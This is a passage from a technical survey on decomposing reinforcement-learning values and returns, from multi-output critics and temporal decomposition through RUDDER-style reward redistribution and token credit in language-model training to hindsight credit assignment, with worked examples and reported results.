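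The remedy was an extra input that measures how long the lander has been still. Two new predictors of the landing reward, one with the extra input and one without, were fitted to 2,000 recorded runs. On the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings, the extra input reduced the typical error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation with the actual returns from 0.52 to nearly 1. Because these predictors were trained directly on returns, the result shows that the information was missing but not how much SAC-D's own output would improve.

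The crash output had a different fault. After the agent had learned to land, the predictions wavered around zero and were sometimes positive, even though a crash only gives a penalty and so its value cannot be above zero. Juozapaitis and colleagues saw a more extreme version with HRA, which predicted huge positive values for sources that only give penalties. They traced these to Adam, a common training algorithm whose adaptive step sizes can push an estimate slightly above zero early in training. Bootstrapping then feeds the error back into later targets.

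MacGlashan and colleagues capped the training target for crashes at zero and added a penalty for positive outputs:

target = min(0, r + γ Q(s′, a′))

This kept the predictions negative but did not affect how well the agent learned. The demonstration stored 20,000 steps of past experience instead of a million, because the fault was clearest with a small store.

If the critic had only one output, an opposite error in another source could have hidden this error. MacGlashan and colleagues also use the separate outputs to measure how much each source influences the choice of action, which differs from its share of the value.

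### Why influence predictors do not add up

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate model for each reward source, called an influence predictor, while the agent learns. Its update is:

Uᵢ(s, a) ← |rᵢ| + γ maxₐ′ Uᵢ(s′, a′)

The update is meant to measure how strongly each source affects a state, so it uses the size of the reward and ignores its sign. It also lets each predictor choose its own best action, as HRA does. In the coin game, the predictors would give 1.47 for coins, 1.18 for the gem and 0.36 for the trap, totaling 3.01. Restoring the trap's minus sign lowers the total to about 2.3, still well above 1.63.

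The separate maximum is especially misleading for penalties, because it describes an agent that seeks penalties out. If the agent switched to the safe route, the trap would contribute nothing to its value, but the trap's predictor would still output 0.36.

In a simple grid world, Alabdulkarim and colleagues also used a discount of 0.5 for the predictors and 0.99 for the agent. A reward ten steps away is therefore discounted to 90% of its size for the agent but to 0.1% for the predictors. The positive predictor minus the negative one still identified the agent's action 72% of the time, so the predictors contained some information about the agent's choices, but they were not components of its value.

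The second experiment used 15 predictors in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The predictors learned from the agent's runs, using its training method, so they had no separate maximum. With the signs restored, the sum of their predictions differed from the agent's value estimate by an average of 3.13% over nine test runs on one map.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues still ignored the signs of the rewards during training in Crafter, except for health, which can rise or fall. This is harmless for a fixed policy, because if a source only gives penalties, reversing the sign of every reward just reverses the sign of the average. The same is not true of a maximum over actions, because reversing the rewards changes which action is best.

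### Splitting the value by time

Temporal Reward Decomposition, the method of Towers and colleagues, gives the critic one output for each of the next N steps and one more for everything after that. Let q(k) be the output for delay k, and let q′ stand for the outputs at the next state, for the action with the highest total. The training targets are:

q(0) ← r
q(k) ← γ q′(k − 1), for k from 1 to N − 1
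q(rest) ← γ [q′(N − 1) + q′(rest)]

A reward three steps away from the next state is four steps away from the current one, so the targets are the next state's outputs shifted one place later. Combining the last two outputs keeps the total number the same.

With N = 4 and the drone example's discount of 0.95, the outputs one step down the lower path are [1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0]. Discounting these and shifting them one place to the right gives the outputs for going down, [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81], which total 3.52. The outputs for going up are [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26].

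The targets also add up to r + γ times the total at the next state, which is the ordinary target. Training only the sum on this target does not determine the separate outputs, because many different splits have the same sum. Towers and colleagues tried this, and it failed to recover the rewards at each step. For long horizons, they let each output cover several steps, which keeps the network small but makes the timing of rewards less precise.

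The method was tested on three Atari games: Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms Pacman. Each new agent started from an existing one. It learned first from the old agent's stored experience and then from its own play, with an extra training term that rewarded it for imitating the old policy. In one setting with 25 single-step outputs, the new agents scored slightly higher than the old ones in all three games, for example 2,756 against 2,433 in Ms Pacman. Training was about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274, partly because the old agent ran alongside the new one.

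The outputs peaked about every 8 or 9 steps in Space Invaders and every 15 in Breakout, which fits how often the agent can hit something. Peaks in the near future were sharp, while later ones spread over several steps. Clipping made every reward in these games either 0 or 1, so an undiscounted expected reward of 0.6 means a 60% chance of receiving a reward at that step.

Towers and colleagues also measured the mean squared difference between the new and old agents' total values. It became small in every setting they tried, so the new critic roughly reproduces the old one's totals. This doesn't test the predicted timing of rewards, because moving a predicted reward to the wrong step can leave the total unchanged. The new agent also has its own policy, and if it plays better than the old one, its values should differ.

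### Learning one horizon at a time

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* reaches a similar split by another route. It learns the value of the next h steps for every h up to a limit H:

Qₕ(s, a) ← r + γ Qₕ₋₁(s′, a′), with Q₀ = 0

Each estimate depends only on the one for the next shorter horizon, so no estimate feeds back into itself. This method is called fixed-horizon learning. De Asis and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to keep estimates from growing without bound, as they do in Baird's counterexample.

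Subtracting the values at neighbouring horizons gives the contribution of each step. The value of the first three steps from the start of the coin game is 0.81. It falls to 0.45 when the fourth step is added, stays there with the fifth and rises to 1.63 with the sixth. The differences are 0.81 at delay 2, −0.36 at delay 3 and 1.18 at delay 5.

The method can learn about actions that the policy would not choose, because a′ comes from the policy even when the first action does not. It can also predict events instead of rewards. If each event has a fixed reward, its expected contribution is its probability times that reward.

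The test was a taxi game with limited fuel and random traffic delays. With 10 units of fuel, the predictions showed the taxi picking up its passenger after 4 or 5 steps and finishing after about 10. With 9 units, they showed it refuelling first, with the pickup and drop-off from step 18 onwards. The two charts made the policy's fuel threshold obvious.

The game was small enough to calculate the exact probabilities, and the root mean square error against them was at most 0.024 for any type of event. This average is low partly because most events are very unlikely at most delays. The largest errors were 0.12 to 0.28 for actions the policy chose and about 0.2 to 0.8 for other actions. The explanations are therefore usually accurate, but they can be badly wrong for rejected actions, which are the ones someone will check to find out why the policy didn't choose differently.

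The taxi study compared its predictions with what actually happens under the policy, whereas Towers and colleagues compared theirs with an older critic's output. A method that does well on one test may do poorly on the other.

### Splitting the value by what happens next

Tsuchiya, Mori and Egi (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Based on Q-Value Decomposition by Expected State Transitions*, start from the old critic. Working at Hitachi, they tested an agent that places power-supply vehicles in three areas before an accident causes a blackout. A user divides the possible next events into kinds, such as accidents in area 1, and the method trains an extra critic for each kind. Critic k learns only from transitions of kind k, but its target takes the value of the next state from the old critic:

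Qₖ(s, a) ← r + γ maxₐ′ Q_old(s′, a′)

If each extra critic used its own value for the next state, its estimates would be based on the same kind of accident happening at every later step. The old critic's value for that state allows for all kinds of accident after the first.

Let pₖ be the probability of kind k. If the extra critics have learned their targets exactly and the kinds don't overlap, then:

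Σₖ pₖ Qₖ(s, a) = Q_old(s, a) + E[δ]

Here δ is the old critic's TD error. The extra critics' outputs therefore add up to the old critic's estimate only where its average TD error is zero. Tsuchiya and colleagues report a 3.5% gap between the two for the agent's preferred action, which is to place 15 vehicles in each area.

This method can explain some errors in the old critic. Suppose the old critic for the coin game outputs 1.77 for the risky route at the fork, where the true value is 1.12. If the error comes from valuing the gem at 5.6 instead of 4, the extra critics give 4.54 for the path to the gem, −2 for the trap and 0 for finding nothing. Their weighted average is also 1.77, and the error is in the 4.54, which should be 3.24. If the error comes from treating the gem as 70% likely, the extra critics give 3.24, −2 and 0. Their weighted average is 1.12, and the 0.65 difference from the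 old critic's output shows that its probabilities are wrong.

However, the split covers only one step. At the start of the coin game, only one next state is possible, so a single extra critic receives the whole 2.10 and the value remains undivided. Even at the fork, the old critic supplies the 4.54 as a single number, which could represent one large reward or several small ones. Tsuchiya and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest applying the method repeatedly under assumptions about later events. With their four kinds of accident, looking three steps ahead would mean 4³ = 64 combinations.

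Training with four extra critics took about five times as long as training the agent alone, although the critics can train in parallel. The experiment also showed why the agent placed a lower value on moving five vehicles from area 3 to area 1. That plan would fully cover accidents in area 1 but leave the agent exposed to severe ones in area 3.

### Whether the new critic explains the old one

Suppose we retrain the coin game's critic with three outputs and get 0.81, 1.18 and −0.36. These are the true component values, and they describe the rewards that follow as well as a very large batch of rollouts would. But they add up to 1.63, and the old critic still outputs 2.10. The new critic doesn't reproduce the old one's mistake, so we can't use its outputs to assign the remaining 0.47 to particular rewards.

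Matching totals are also inconclusive, for the same reasons as a residual of zero. For example, the totals could match because the new critic ignores the trap's penalty and the old one overvalues the gem by the same amount. Agreement across many varied states is better evidence, but the two critics could still have learned from different rewards.

Retraining does reproduce the old critic's errors in one case, when the critic is a table with one entry per state or a weighted sum of fixed features. Each update to such a critic is proportional to the TD error, and the separate TD errors add up to the ordinary one. The new critic's outputs will therefore add up to the old critic's value after every update, provided that they start with the same total and the new critic sees the same data in the same order with the same step sizes. If the old critic reached 2.10 because 70% of its training runs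 happened to find the gem, replaying those runs would give 0.81, 1.65 and −0.36, which assigns the whole excess to the gem. Any remaining effect of the starting values would need its own output, because no reward caused it.

This match fails for neural networks because each update to the shared layers depends on all the outputs, so a network with three outputs learns different internal features from a network with one, even on the same data. A compromise is to freeze the old critic's internal layers and train only new final layers. The new outputs are then weighted sums of fixed features. If the old final layer had fully converged on the same data, the sum of the new outputs would converge to the old critic's output. The result would show how each source's rewards contribute given the old critic's features, but not how those features arose.

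Penalizing any difference from the old critic during training can also force the totals to agree, but this doesn't explain the residual. The network could add the extra 0.47 to its output for the coin, the gem or the trap, and the penalty doesn't favour the source that caused the error.

If the critic has separate outputs from the start, as in SAC-D, there is no earlier single estimate to decompose. The policy learns from the sum of the outputs, so they add up exactly to the value it uses. The outputs can still be inaccurate predictions of the rewards. For example, the positive crash values contributed to the critic's total, even though no crash ever gave a positive reward. Labeling the outputs makes such errors easier to find, and rollouts can then be used to check each output separately.

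### Whether people benefit

User studies suggest that these explanations help people predict what an agent will do and identify its priorities, but the studies don't test whether the explanations are true to the critic. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) showed people bar charts of component values for agents in a driving game (127 participants) and in Pacman (159 participants). The charts significantly improved people's ability to identify each agent's priorities, but did not make them more confident or satisfied than video summaries did. Septon and colleagues suggest that the task may have suited the charts especially well. Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested their explanations on 81 people, who each predicted an agent's route twice. Of those who saw explanations based on influence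 predictors, 86% were right both times, compared with 55% of those who saw no explanation. People who saw the agent's total values were right 67% of the time, which was not significantly different from the influence-predictor group. The driving and Pacman agents used HRA, and the influence predictors also had separate maxima, so people benefited from component values that need not add up to the value of the agent's policy.

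## Return decomposition with RUDDER and its successors

Rollouts and separate outputs divide a state's value among the rewards that come after it. Return decomposition instead predicts an episode's total reward and divides that prediction back among the episode's steps, so that each step gets credit for how much it changed the outcome.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known version of return decomposition. The method is meant to help agents learn faster from delayed rewards, not to explain critics. The credits it produces are not component values, though the two are easy to confuse.

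### Learning from delayed rewards

Suppose an agent picks up a key early in an episode and gets a treasure hundreds of steps later. Bootstrapping passes the treasure's value back one step at a time. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed to correct the early estimates can grow exponentially with the delay. Monte Carlo estimation avoids this step-by-step propagation, but noise from the episode's other rewards can hide the effect of one early action.

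"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" gives the example of someone who repairs and sells pocket watches and is deciding whether a particular brand is worth repairing. The repairer knows the sale price but not the costs of repair and delivery, and bad weather raises delivery costs regardless of brand. A model trained on completed deliveries can learn how much bad weather adds. After subtracting that amount, the repairer needs far fewer sales to tell whether the brand is profitable.

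### Moving the reward without changing the task

RUDDER replaces the delayed reward with new rewards that arrive earlier. Two decision processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return from the start in both. They are strictly return-equivalent if the expected return also matches on every individual episode. Giving the coin game's total reward all at once at the end, or in equal parts over the episode, would produce a strictly return-equivalent game.

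A reward redistribution is any procedure that moves reward between the steps of an episode without changing the total. It always produces a strictly return-equivalent process, so the best policies stay the same. Because this is true even of a poor redistribution, return equivalence doesn't determine which steps should receive the reward.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, after every step, the expected sum of the rewards still to come is zero. Let q̃(s, a) be the value of action a in state s when the whole return arrives at the end of the episode. For redistributions that depend only on the current and previous state and action, they prove that optimality is equivalent to this condition:

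E[ new reward at step t ] = q̃(s(t), a(t)) − q̃(s(t−1), a(t−1))

One direction of the proof is a telescoping sum. The differences from step t + 1 to the end add up to the last action value minus the one at step t. On average, the last action value equals the one at step t, so the expected sum is zero. (A reward that depends on two consecutive steps doesn't fit the standard definition of a Markov decision process, so the paper defines a wider class that allows it.)

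Under an optimal redistribution, the value of an action is the average of the new reward it receives immediately, so learning that value only requires averaging these rewards. The average differs from q̃(s, a) by an amount that depends only on the state, so the ranking of the actions in each state stays the same.

The redistributed rewards can't be used to split a state's value into contributions from future rewards. The redistribution has already moved all future reward to earlier steps, so a critic trained on the redistributed rewards would have no future reward to predict.

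### What RUDDER credits in the coin game

RUDDER's theory assumes finite episodes without discounting. Without discounting, the start of the coin game is worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × (−2) = 2.5 on the risky route, and a perfect return predictor starts at that value. The predictor estimates the total for the whole episode, including rewards the agent has already received. Collecting the coin doesn't change the prediction, because the coin was certain. One step after the fork, the agent can see what lies ahead, and the prediction changes to 5, −1 or 1.

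| Step | Gem run (50%) | Trap run (25%) | Empty run (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Coin collected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome becomes visible | +2.5 | −3.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Gem collected | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Total | 5 | −1 | 1 | 2.5 |

RUDDER credits the step at which an outcome becomes predictable, which may not be the step that gives the reward. Picking up the coin or the gem gets no credit because the prediction already included its reward. In the empty run, a step with no reward gets a credit of −1.5 because the agent could still expect 1.5 on average at the fork. Hitting the trap lowers the prediction by 3.5, which is the same 1.5 plus the penalty of 2.

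Arjona-Medina and colleagues give a general formula that explains why the coin gets zero credit. When all of a game's reward is delayed until the end, each action value equals the action value under the original reward timing plus the rewards collected so far. Collecting the coin lowers the expected future reward from 2.5 to 1.5 and raises the collected reward from 0 to 1, so their sum stays at 2.5. After the first step, a perfect predictor's credits are therefore the TD errors of an exact, undiscounted critic.

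The component values without discounting are 1 for the coin, 2 for the gem and −0.5 for the trap, which add up to 2.5. RUDDER instead assigns the entire 2.5 to the first step as a single number and then records how later events change it. These changes average to zero, so they don't show how the 2.5 was divided among the coin, gem and trap.

RUDDER's credits show the effect of individual decisions, which component values don't. If the agent departs from its policy at the fork and takes the safe route, it will finish with 2 points, and the prediction falls by 0.5 as soon as it chooses. That −0.5 is more useful than any component value for finding which decision in a long episode lost the agent points.

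### The return predictor and explaining away

In practice, the true action values are unknown, so RUDDER trains a function g to predict the return from the sequence of states and actions. This is ordinary regression on completed episodes. The credit for step t is the change in the prediction when that step is added:

h(t) = g(steps 0 to t) − g(steps 0 to t − 1)

The first step's credit is the first prediction. The predictor is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one step at a time and stores information for later use in memory cells.

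On a single episode, the credits add up to the network's final prediction, which can differ from the actual return because the network is wrong or the reward is random. RUDDER adds the difference as an extra reward after the last step, or spreads it evenly over the episode. The total therefore always equals the actual return, even when the predictor is bad, so this match is not evidence that the individual credits are correct.

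A network can also predict the return accurately without identifying the actions that caused it. If the last state includes the score, the network can predict the return from that state alone and doesn't need to store information about earlier actions. The actions that earned the return then get no credit, a problem Arjona-Medina and colleagues call explaining away.

To avoid this, they feed the network the differences between consecutive states instead of the states themselves. If a flag in the state shows that the agent has a key, the flag stays on after the agent takes the key, but the flag's difference is nonzero only at the step when the agent takes it. The LSTM therefore has to store that event to predict the treasure, and its prediction changes at that step.

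Their theory assumes that the differences at separate steps are statistically independent. The coin game violates this assumption because the step that reveals the gem's route always leads to the step that collects the gem. A network trained only to get the final prediction right could ignore the step that reveals the route and count rewards as they arrive, with +1 for the coin, +4 for the gem and −2 for the trap. Its final predictions would be perfect, but its credits would be the original rewards.

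Training the network to predict the return at every step encourages it to recognize the gem's route early, because doing so reduces the error at intermediate steps. In the Atari experiments, the training loss included these intermediate errors but gave them a tenth of the weight of the final error. Which steps receive credit can therefore depend on how the network is trained as well as on the game.

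### Three kinds of contribution analysis

One kind of contribution analysis takes differences between consecutive predictions, so it requires a network that predicts the return at every step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also describe two methods for networks that predict the return only at the end.

Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input x′, such as all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. At each point on the way, it measures how strongly the output F responds to each input. The contribution of input i is:

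(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line

These contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). Layer-wise relevance propagation instead starts at the output and works backwards through the network. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

Suppose that a treasure worth 4 requires both a key and a door. Half of all runs find the key, and half of those go on to find the door. The final prediction is F = 4kd, where k and d are 1 if the agent found the key and the door and 0 otherwise. On a successful run, the methods give:

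| Method | Start or baseline | Key | Door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction differences | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Relevance propagation, equal split | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The equal split is the simplest of the paper's several rules for propagating relevance through a product. Prediction differences assign 1 to the key because it raises the chance of treasure from 25% to 50%, and 2 to the door because it raises the chance to 100%.

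If the agent finds the key but never reaches the door, integrated gradients assigns no credit for finding the key, while prediction differences still assign a credit of 1. Integrated gradients and relevance propagation use information from later in the episode, so an action's credit varies with what happens afterwards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prefer prediction differences because these avoid the extra variance.

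RUDDER rejects sensitivity analysis because the gradient at the actual input measures only the effect of a slight change, which can miss how much an action contributed. Setting one input to zero at a time is also unreliable. If reaching a treasure worth 4 requires both a key and a door, this method credits each with 4, for a total of 8. If either of two keys could open the door, it gives both keys nothing.

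### Results on artificial tasks and Atari games

The paper tests RUDDER on three artificial tasks, each of which exposes a weakness in another method:

- **Grid World** gives the agent a 50% chance of 1,000 points at the end of the episode if it has visited a bomb to defuse it. Every move towards the bomb costs a little, and every move away earns a little. This is hard for bootstrapping.
- **The Choice** has the agent pick one of two branches of a tree and then move through it at random, receiving the sum of what it passed at the end. Only the first choice matters, but noise hides its effect from Monte Carlo estimation.
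- **Trace-Back** costs the agent 50 points if it moves up and then right, but pays 150 at the end. Any other opening earns 50 points, and the later moves make no difference. This is hard for methods that add shaping rewards.

RUDDER needed significantly fewer episodes than every alternative to reach 90% of the best possible return in all three tasks. In Trace-Back with a delay of 20 steps, it took about 1,050 episodes on average. The best shaping method took about 35,900, and Q(λ), a version of Q-learning that passes rewards back over several steps at once, took about 187,000.

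The results on 52 Atari games were more mixed. Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared proximal policy optimization with and without RUDDER, using three random seeds. RUDDER had the higher average score during training, their measure of learning speed, in 32 games and the higher final score in 29. If a fair coin decided each game, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 23 would occur about half the time.

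The improvement was much clearer in four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards. The final score rose from 56 to 192 in Bowling, from 616 to 1,827 in Solaris, from 1,616 to 4,770 in Seaquest and from 820 to 1,350 in Venture. In Seaquest, RUDDER rewarded the agent for surfacing to refill its oxygen, which earns no immediate reward in the game itself.

"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" attributes most of the method's failures on Atari games to the LSTM. The LSTM learned slowly in Breakout, overfitted to the first levels of Qbert and suffered from explaining away in Double Dunk. In Hero it produced spurious rewards, and the final score fell from 32,383 to 15,068. The paper also warns that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences, and that RUDDER may not help when rewards aren't delayed, because training the LSTM takes extra time.

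Scores measure how well the agent learned, so they are only indirect evidence about the credits. The paper also shows examples of sensible-looking credits. In Bowling, RUDDER moved the reward from the end of the turn to the actions that steered the ball towards the pins.

### Applying the method to a trained critic

Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that replacing the LSTM with a trained feedforward critic, which sees only the current state, leads to spurious contributions that hinder learning. This method credits each step with the change in the critic's output, plus any reward received.

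A feedforward network estimates the value of each state separately, so each estimate has its own error. If nothing important happens between two states, the correct credit is zero, but the difference between the errors appears as credit. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.2, the spurious credits have a standard deviation of 0.28. An LSTM carries most of its internal state from one step to the next, so the errors in consecutive estimates tend to be similar and mostly cancel. If their correlation is 0.9, the standard deviation of the spurious credits falls to 0.09.

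This warning applies to the many critics for games and robots that are feedforward networks. A critic whose output stays constant has the opposite problem. If it outputs 0.5 throughout a correct answer to a mathematics problem, the first token gets 0.5, the final reward adds another 0.5, and the reasoning steps in between get no credit.

These credits accurately describe how the critic's output changes, but they are misleading as an account of the environment. Without discounting, a critic that treats the gem as 70% likely outputs 3.3 at the start of the coin game. The first step gets 3.3, the coin gets 0, and the steps after the fork get −0.8 on average. The −0.8 shows where the critic is wrong, much as a plot of its TD errors would, but the credits cannot divide the 3.3 among future rewards. Integrated gradients or relevance propagation could divide it only among the features of the current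 state.

The ordinary procedure explains the output of a separate return predictor, not the critic's. In the Atari experiments, this predictor was an LSTM trained on a store of up to 128 stretches of play, chosen for their unusual returns or large prediction errors. The LSTM had its own training loss and errors, but it depended partly on the critic. It received visual features from the network that contained the critic, and the critic's estimate filled in the missing future reward when a stretch stopped before the end of an episode.

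The predictor can also help the agent learn even if it estimates value poorly. On one of the artificial tasks, Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that the LSTM's early predictions were still too inaccurate to serve as a value function when RUDDER had solved the task. Faster learning is therefore weak evidence that the predictor's account would match a good critic's, let alone that of the particular critic someone wants to explain.

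### Aligning a few good episodes

An LSTM needs many episodes to learn from, including successful ones, which may be extremely rare in a hard task. Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2020), in *Align-RUDDER*, replace it with sequence alignment, a technique biologists use to find the parts that related proteins have in common. Their method has five steps:

1. Group the changes between consecutive states into a small number of event types, so that each demonstration becomes a sequence of events.
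2. Set the scores for matching events, with higher scores for rarer ones and usually a small penalty for mismatches.
3. Align the demonstrations with each other.
4. Build a profile of which events occur at which positions in the alignment.
5. Score a new episode against the profile after every step, and give each step credit in proportion to the change in the score.

In a simple game where the agent must take a key and then open a chest, Patil and colleagues knew which events mattered, so they could check the credits directly. They counted an event as detected if it received more credit than the average step. With 2, 5 or 10 training episodes, alignment detected 96% of these events on average and the LSTM 46%. In Minecraft, an agent trained with the method occasionally mined a diamond.

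Alignment works best with about 20 types of event, because with too many, good matches can't be told apart from chance ones. The demonstrations also have to follow the same underlying strategy. More importantly for explanation, the score measures how closely an episode resembles successful ones, not its expected return. If all the demonstrations of the coin game were gem runs with three events (the coin, the gem's route and the gem), each event would occur once in every demonstration. All three would then score equally, and each would get 1.67 of the return of 5. The trap would not appear, because no demonstration includes it.

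### Fitting step rewards by regression

Another family of methods assumes that the return is a sum of rewards for individual steps and looks for step rewards r̂ that add up correctly. It minimizes the squared error over many episodes:

loss = E[ (return − Σₜ r̂(s(t), a(t)))² ]

In the coin game, every run on the risky route shares the steps up to the fork. Let c be their total credit, and let g, t and e be the credits for the rest of a gem run, a trap run and an empty run. A perfect fit requires:

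c + g = 5
c + t = −1
c + e = 1

The three equations have four unknowns, so any value of c fits them exactly. With c = 1, the credits after the fork are 4, −2 and 0, which are the actual rewards. With c = 2.5, they are 2.5, −3.5 and −1.5, which are RUDDER's credits. More runs of the same kind won't determine c, because every run includes the coin. Even if c were known, the equations would not determine how to divide it between the coin and the other early steps.

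Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, acknowledge that the regression is ill-posed, because there are far fewer returns than steps. Their main concern is the cost of processing every step of a long episode for each update. They instead choose K of the T steps at random, add up their predicted rewards and multiply by T/K. They prove that this adds a penalty to the loss:

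penalty = E[ T² × Var(r̂ within the episode) × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)) ]

The penalty disappears when K equals T. When K is 1 and all episodes have the same length, each step's best credit is the average return of the episodes that contain it, divided by T. If every run of the coin game lasts six steps, each of the four steps up to the fork gets 2.5/6 = 0.42, and each of the two later steps in a gem run gets 5/6 = 0.83. The six credits in a gem run add up to 3.33, although the run returned 5.

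Ren and colleagues found that the penalty was crucial to their method's performance on simulated robots that received a reward only at the end of an episode. The penalty favours even credits within an episode, which makes the division of credit less arbitrary. This may help learning, but it doesn't show which steps earned the reward.

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Diaster, a compromise between predicting the whole return and fitting a reward to every step. Diaster cuts an episode at a random point and trains a recurrent network to give each part a reward, so that the two rewards add up to the return. A step's credit is the increase in the first part's reward when that step is added to it. This credit depends on all earlier steps, so a second network learns the average credit for each state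 and action.

On seven simulated robot tasks, Diaster did better than RUDDER in all and better than randomized return decomposition in most. Lin and colleagues also varied the number of cuts and found that one or five worked best. The method did badly with no cuts, when the network predicts the return without dividing it, and with a cut after every step, when the method becomes the ordinary regression. In four of the tasks, where the original reward depends mainly on moving forward, steps with more forward movement tended to get more credit. This supports the ranking of the steps but not the exact amounts of credit.

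Diaster preserves the return only on average, and only as closely as its networks fit. Its action values can also differ from the true ones by an amount that depends on the state. This doesn't change which action is best, but it matters a great deal when explaining a value. If the network assigns the steps before the fork a credit of 2.5 instead of 1, the fork's value under the new rewards is 0 instead of 1.5.

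### Dividing credit within a language model's answer

Language models are trained with a single reward at the end of a long answer, which has revived interest in return decomposition. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, compares several answers to the same question and gives every token in an answer the same credit.

*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2026) adapts RUDDER by using the language model itself as the return predictor. The method divides the model's reasoning into segments and calculates two probabilities at each boundary, the probability that the model would give the correct answer if it stopped there and the probability that it would write out a known reference solution. A segment's credit is the change in the sum of these probabilities. The model only has to evaluate existing text, so the method needs no new rollouts.

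When used to train a model with 4 billion parameters, this method beat GRPO on four of five mathematics tests. It scored 90.8% to GRPO's 85.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, but lost on the 2025 examination, 58.3% to 60.0%. Training took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as it did without redistribution. Sampling the intermediate values would have taken far more computation, since doing so for 30 questions with up to 40 segments each took 100 GPU-hours.

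The method requires a reference solution, and its value estimates are too low because they leave out every other way of solving the problem. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the credits could be nonsensical when a problem has several very different solutions. For example, if the reference solution uses geometry, a segment that begins a correct algebraic proof could get negative credit. The method also rescales the credits. In an experiment that used the model's own answers as references, this made every credit positive, even for segments that lowered the chance of success.

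Ielanskyi and colleagues also compared RREDCoT's credits with those from two attribution methods, one that removes each segment in turn and one that uses gradients. The two attribution methods agreed closely with each other, while RREDCoT's credits were closest to those from sampled continuations, especially late in an answer. The researchers explain the difference by distinguishing what contributed to producing the text from what contributed to earning the reward. A token can strongly influence the words that follow without making the answer any more likely to be correct.

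Other recent methods divide a reward according to some measure of each token's influence or relevance:

- **RED**, as the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes it, divides the score of a reward model, a network that rates answers. It fits a linear regression to the network's internal representations to estimate what each token added. This comes closer than RUDDER to explaining an existing network, but it explains a score for text already written, while a critic's estimate concerns rewards still to come.
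- ***Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026)** starts with a reward for each reasoning step. Every token in the step gets the full reward as a baseline, plus an adjustment for its influence. The baseline limits the damage from attribution errors, but the tokens' rewards no longer add up to the step's reward. In a step of 20 tokens, the baselines alone add up to 20 times as much.
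- ***Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026)** handles several rewards at once and redistributes the credit from each separately. If half the credit follows relevance, a token with twice the average relevance gets a weight of 1.5 and an irrelevant one gets 0.5. The weights average 1, so each reward's total stays the same. This keeps the reward sources apart, as component values do, but it divides each one among tokens in the answer instead of predicting how much of it is still to come.

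The total doesn't determine these token credits, because many other divisions would add up to the same amount. The choice among them depends on the measure of influence or relevance.

Credits based on sampled continuations estimate the change in expected reward from one point to the next, so they can be checked by taking more samples. *ProbePO* (2026) estimates this change at a few points in each answer. In one example, with 8 samples per point, the three segments of an answer had credits of +0.34, −0.41 and +0.72. With 32 samples, the credits were +0.41, −0.10 and +0.53. The signs stayed the same, but the middle segment's penalty shrank by about three quarters. A success rate near 50% has a standard error of 0.18 when estimated from 8 samples, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.25.

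## Testing whether a reward would have arrived anyway

A reward's contribution to a state can mean either its component value, which is the part of the state's value that comes from that reward, or the difference an action makes to getting it. In the coin game, the first coin accounts for 0.81 of the start state's value of 1.63, but the agent gets that coin whichever route it takes. The second coin accounts for none of the value, although the agent could get it by taking the safe route.

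Component values describe an agent's prospects, and differences in those values describe the effects of its choices. RUDDER's credits are closer to these differences, but they also rise and fall with the agent's luck. Researchers have tried to isolate an action's effect with several other methods. They designed these methods to speed up learning, so most of the evidence is about how well agents learn.

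### Working backwards from the outcome

The obvious way to measure an action's effect is to try it many times and count what follows. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, turn the question round. Given that the agent later reached a certain state, how likely is it that it had taken this action? Bayes' rule links the two questions:

P(action | state, later state) / P(action | state) = P(later state | state, action) / P(later state | state)

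The left side is the hindsight ratio. It equals 1 if the action doesn't affect the chance of reaching the later state, and exceeds 1 if the action makes that state more likely. Suppose the coin game's agent takes the risky route in 90% of runs. An agent that reaches the gem must have taken the risky route, so that route's ratio is 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 and the safe route's ratio is 0.

Hindsight credit assignment (HCA) uses these ratios to calculate an action's expected advantage:

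A(s, a) = r(s, a) − r̄(s) + E[ Σₖ γᵏ (ratio − 1) r(k) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for the action, r̄(s) is its average under the policy, and the sum starts at k = 1. A reward with a ratio of 1 adds nothing to the sum, including noise. The expectation is over ordinary runs of the policy, so a single run provides information about every action, including those the agent did not take. But each action must have some chance of occurring. If the policy never took the safe route, we could not learn from its runs what that route leads to.

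HCA needs a classifier that predicts the earlier action from a pair of states, and a model of immediate rewards. It uses a critic only when a run stops early, multiplying the critic's estimate for the last state by the hindsight ratio without splitting that estimate into rewards.

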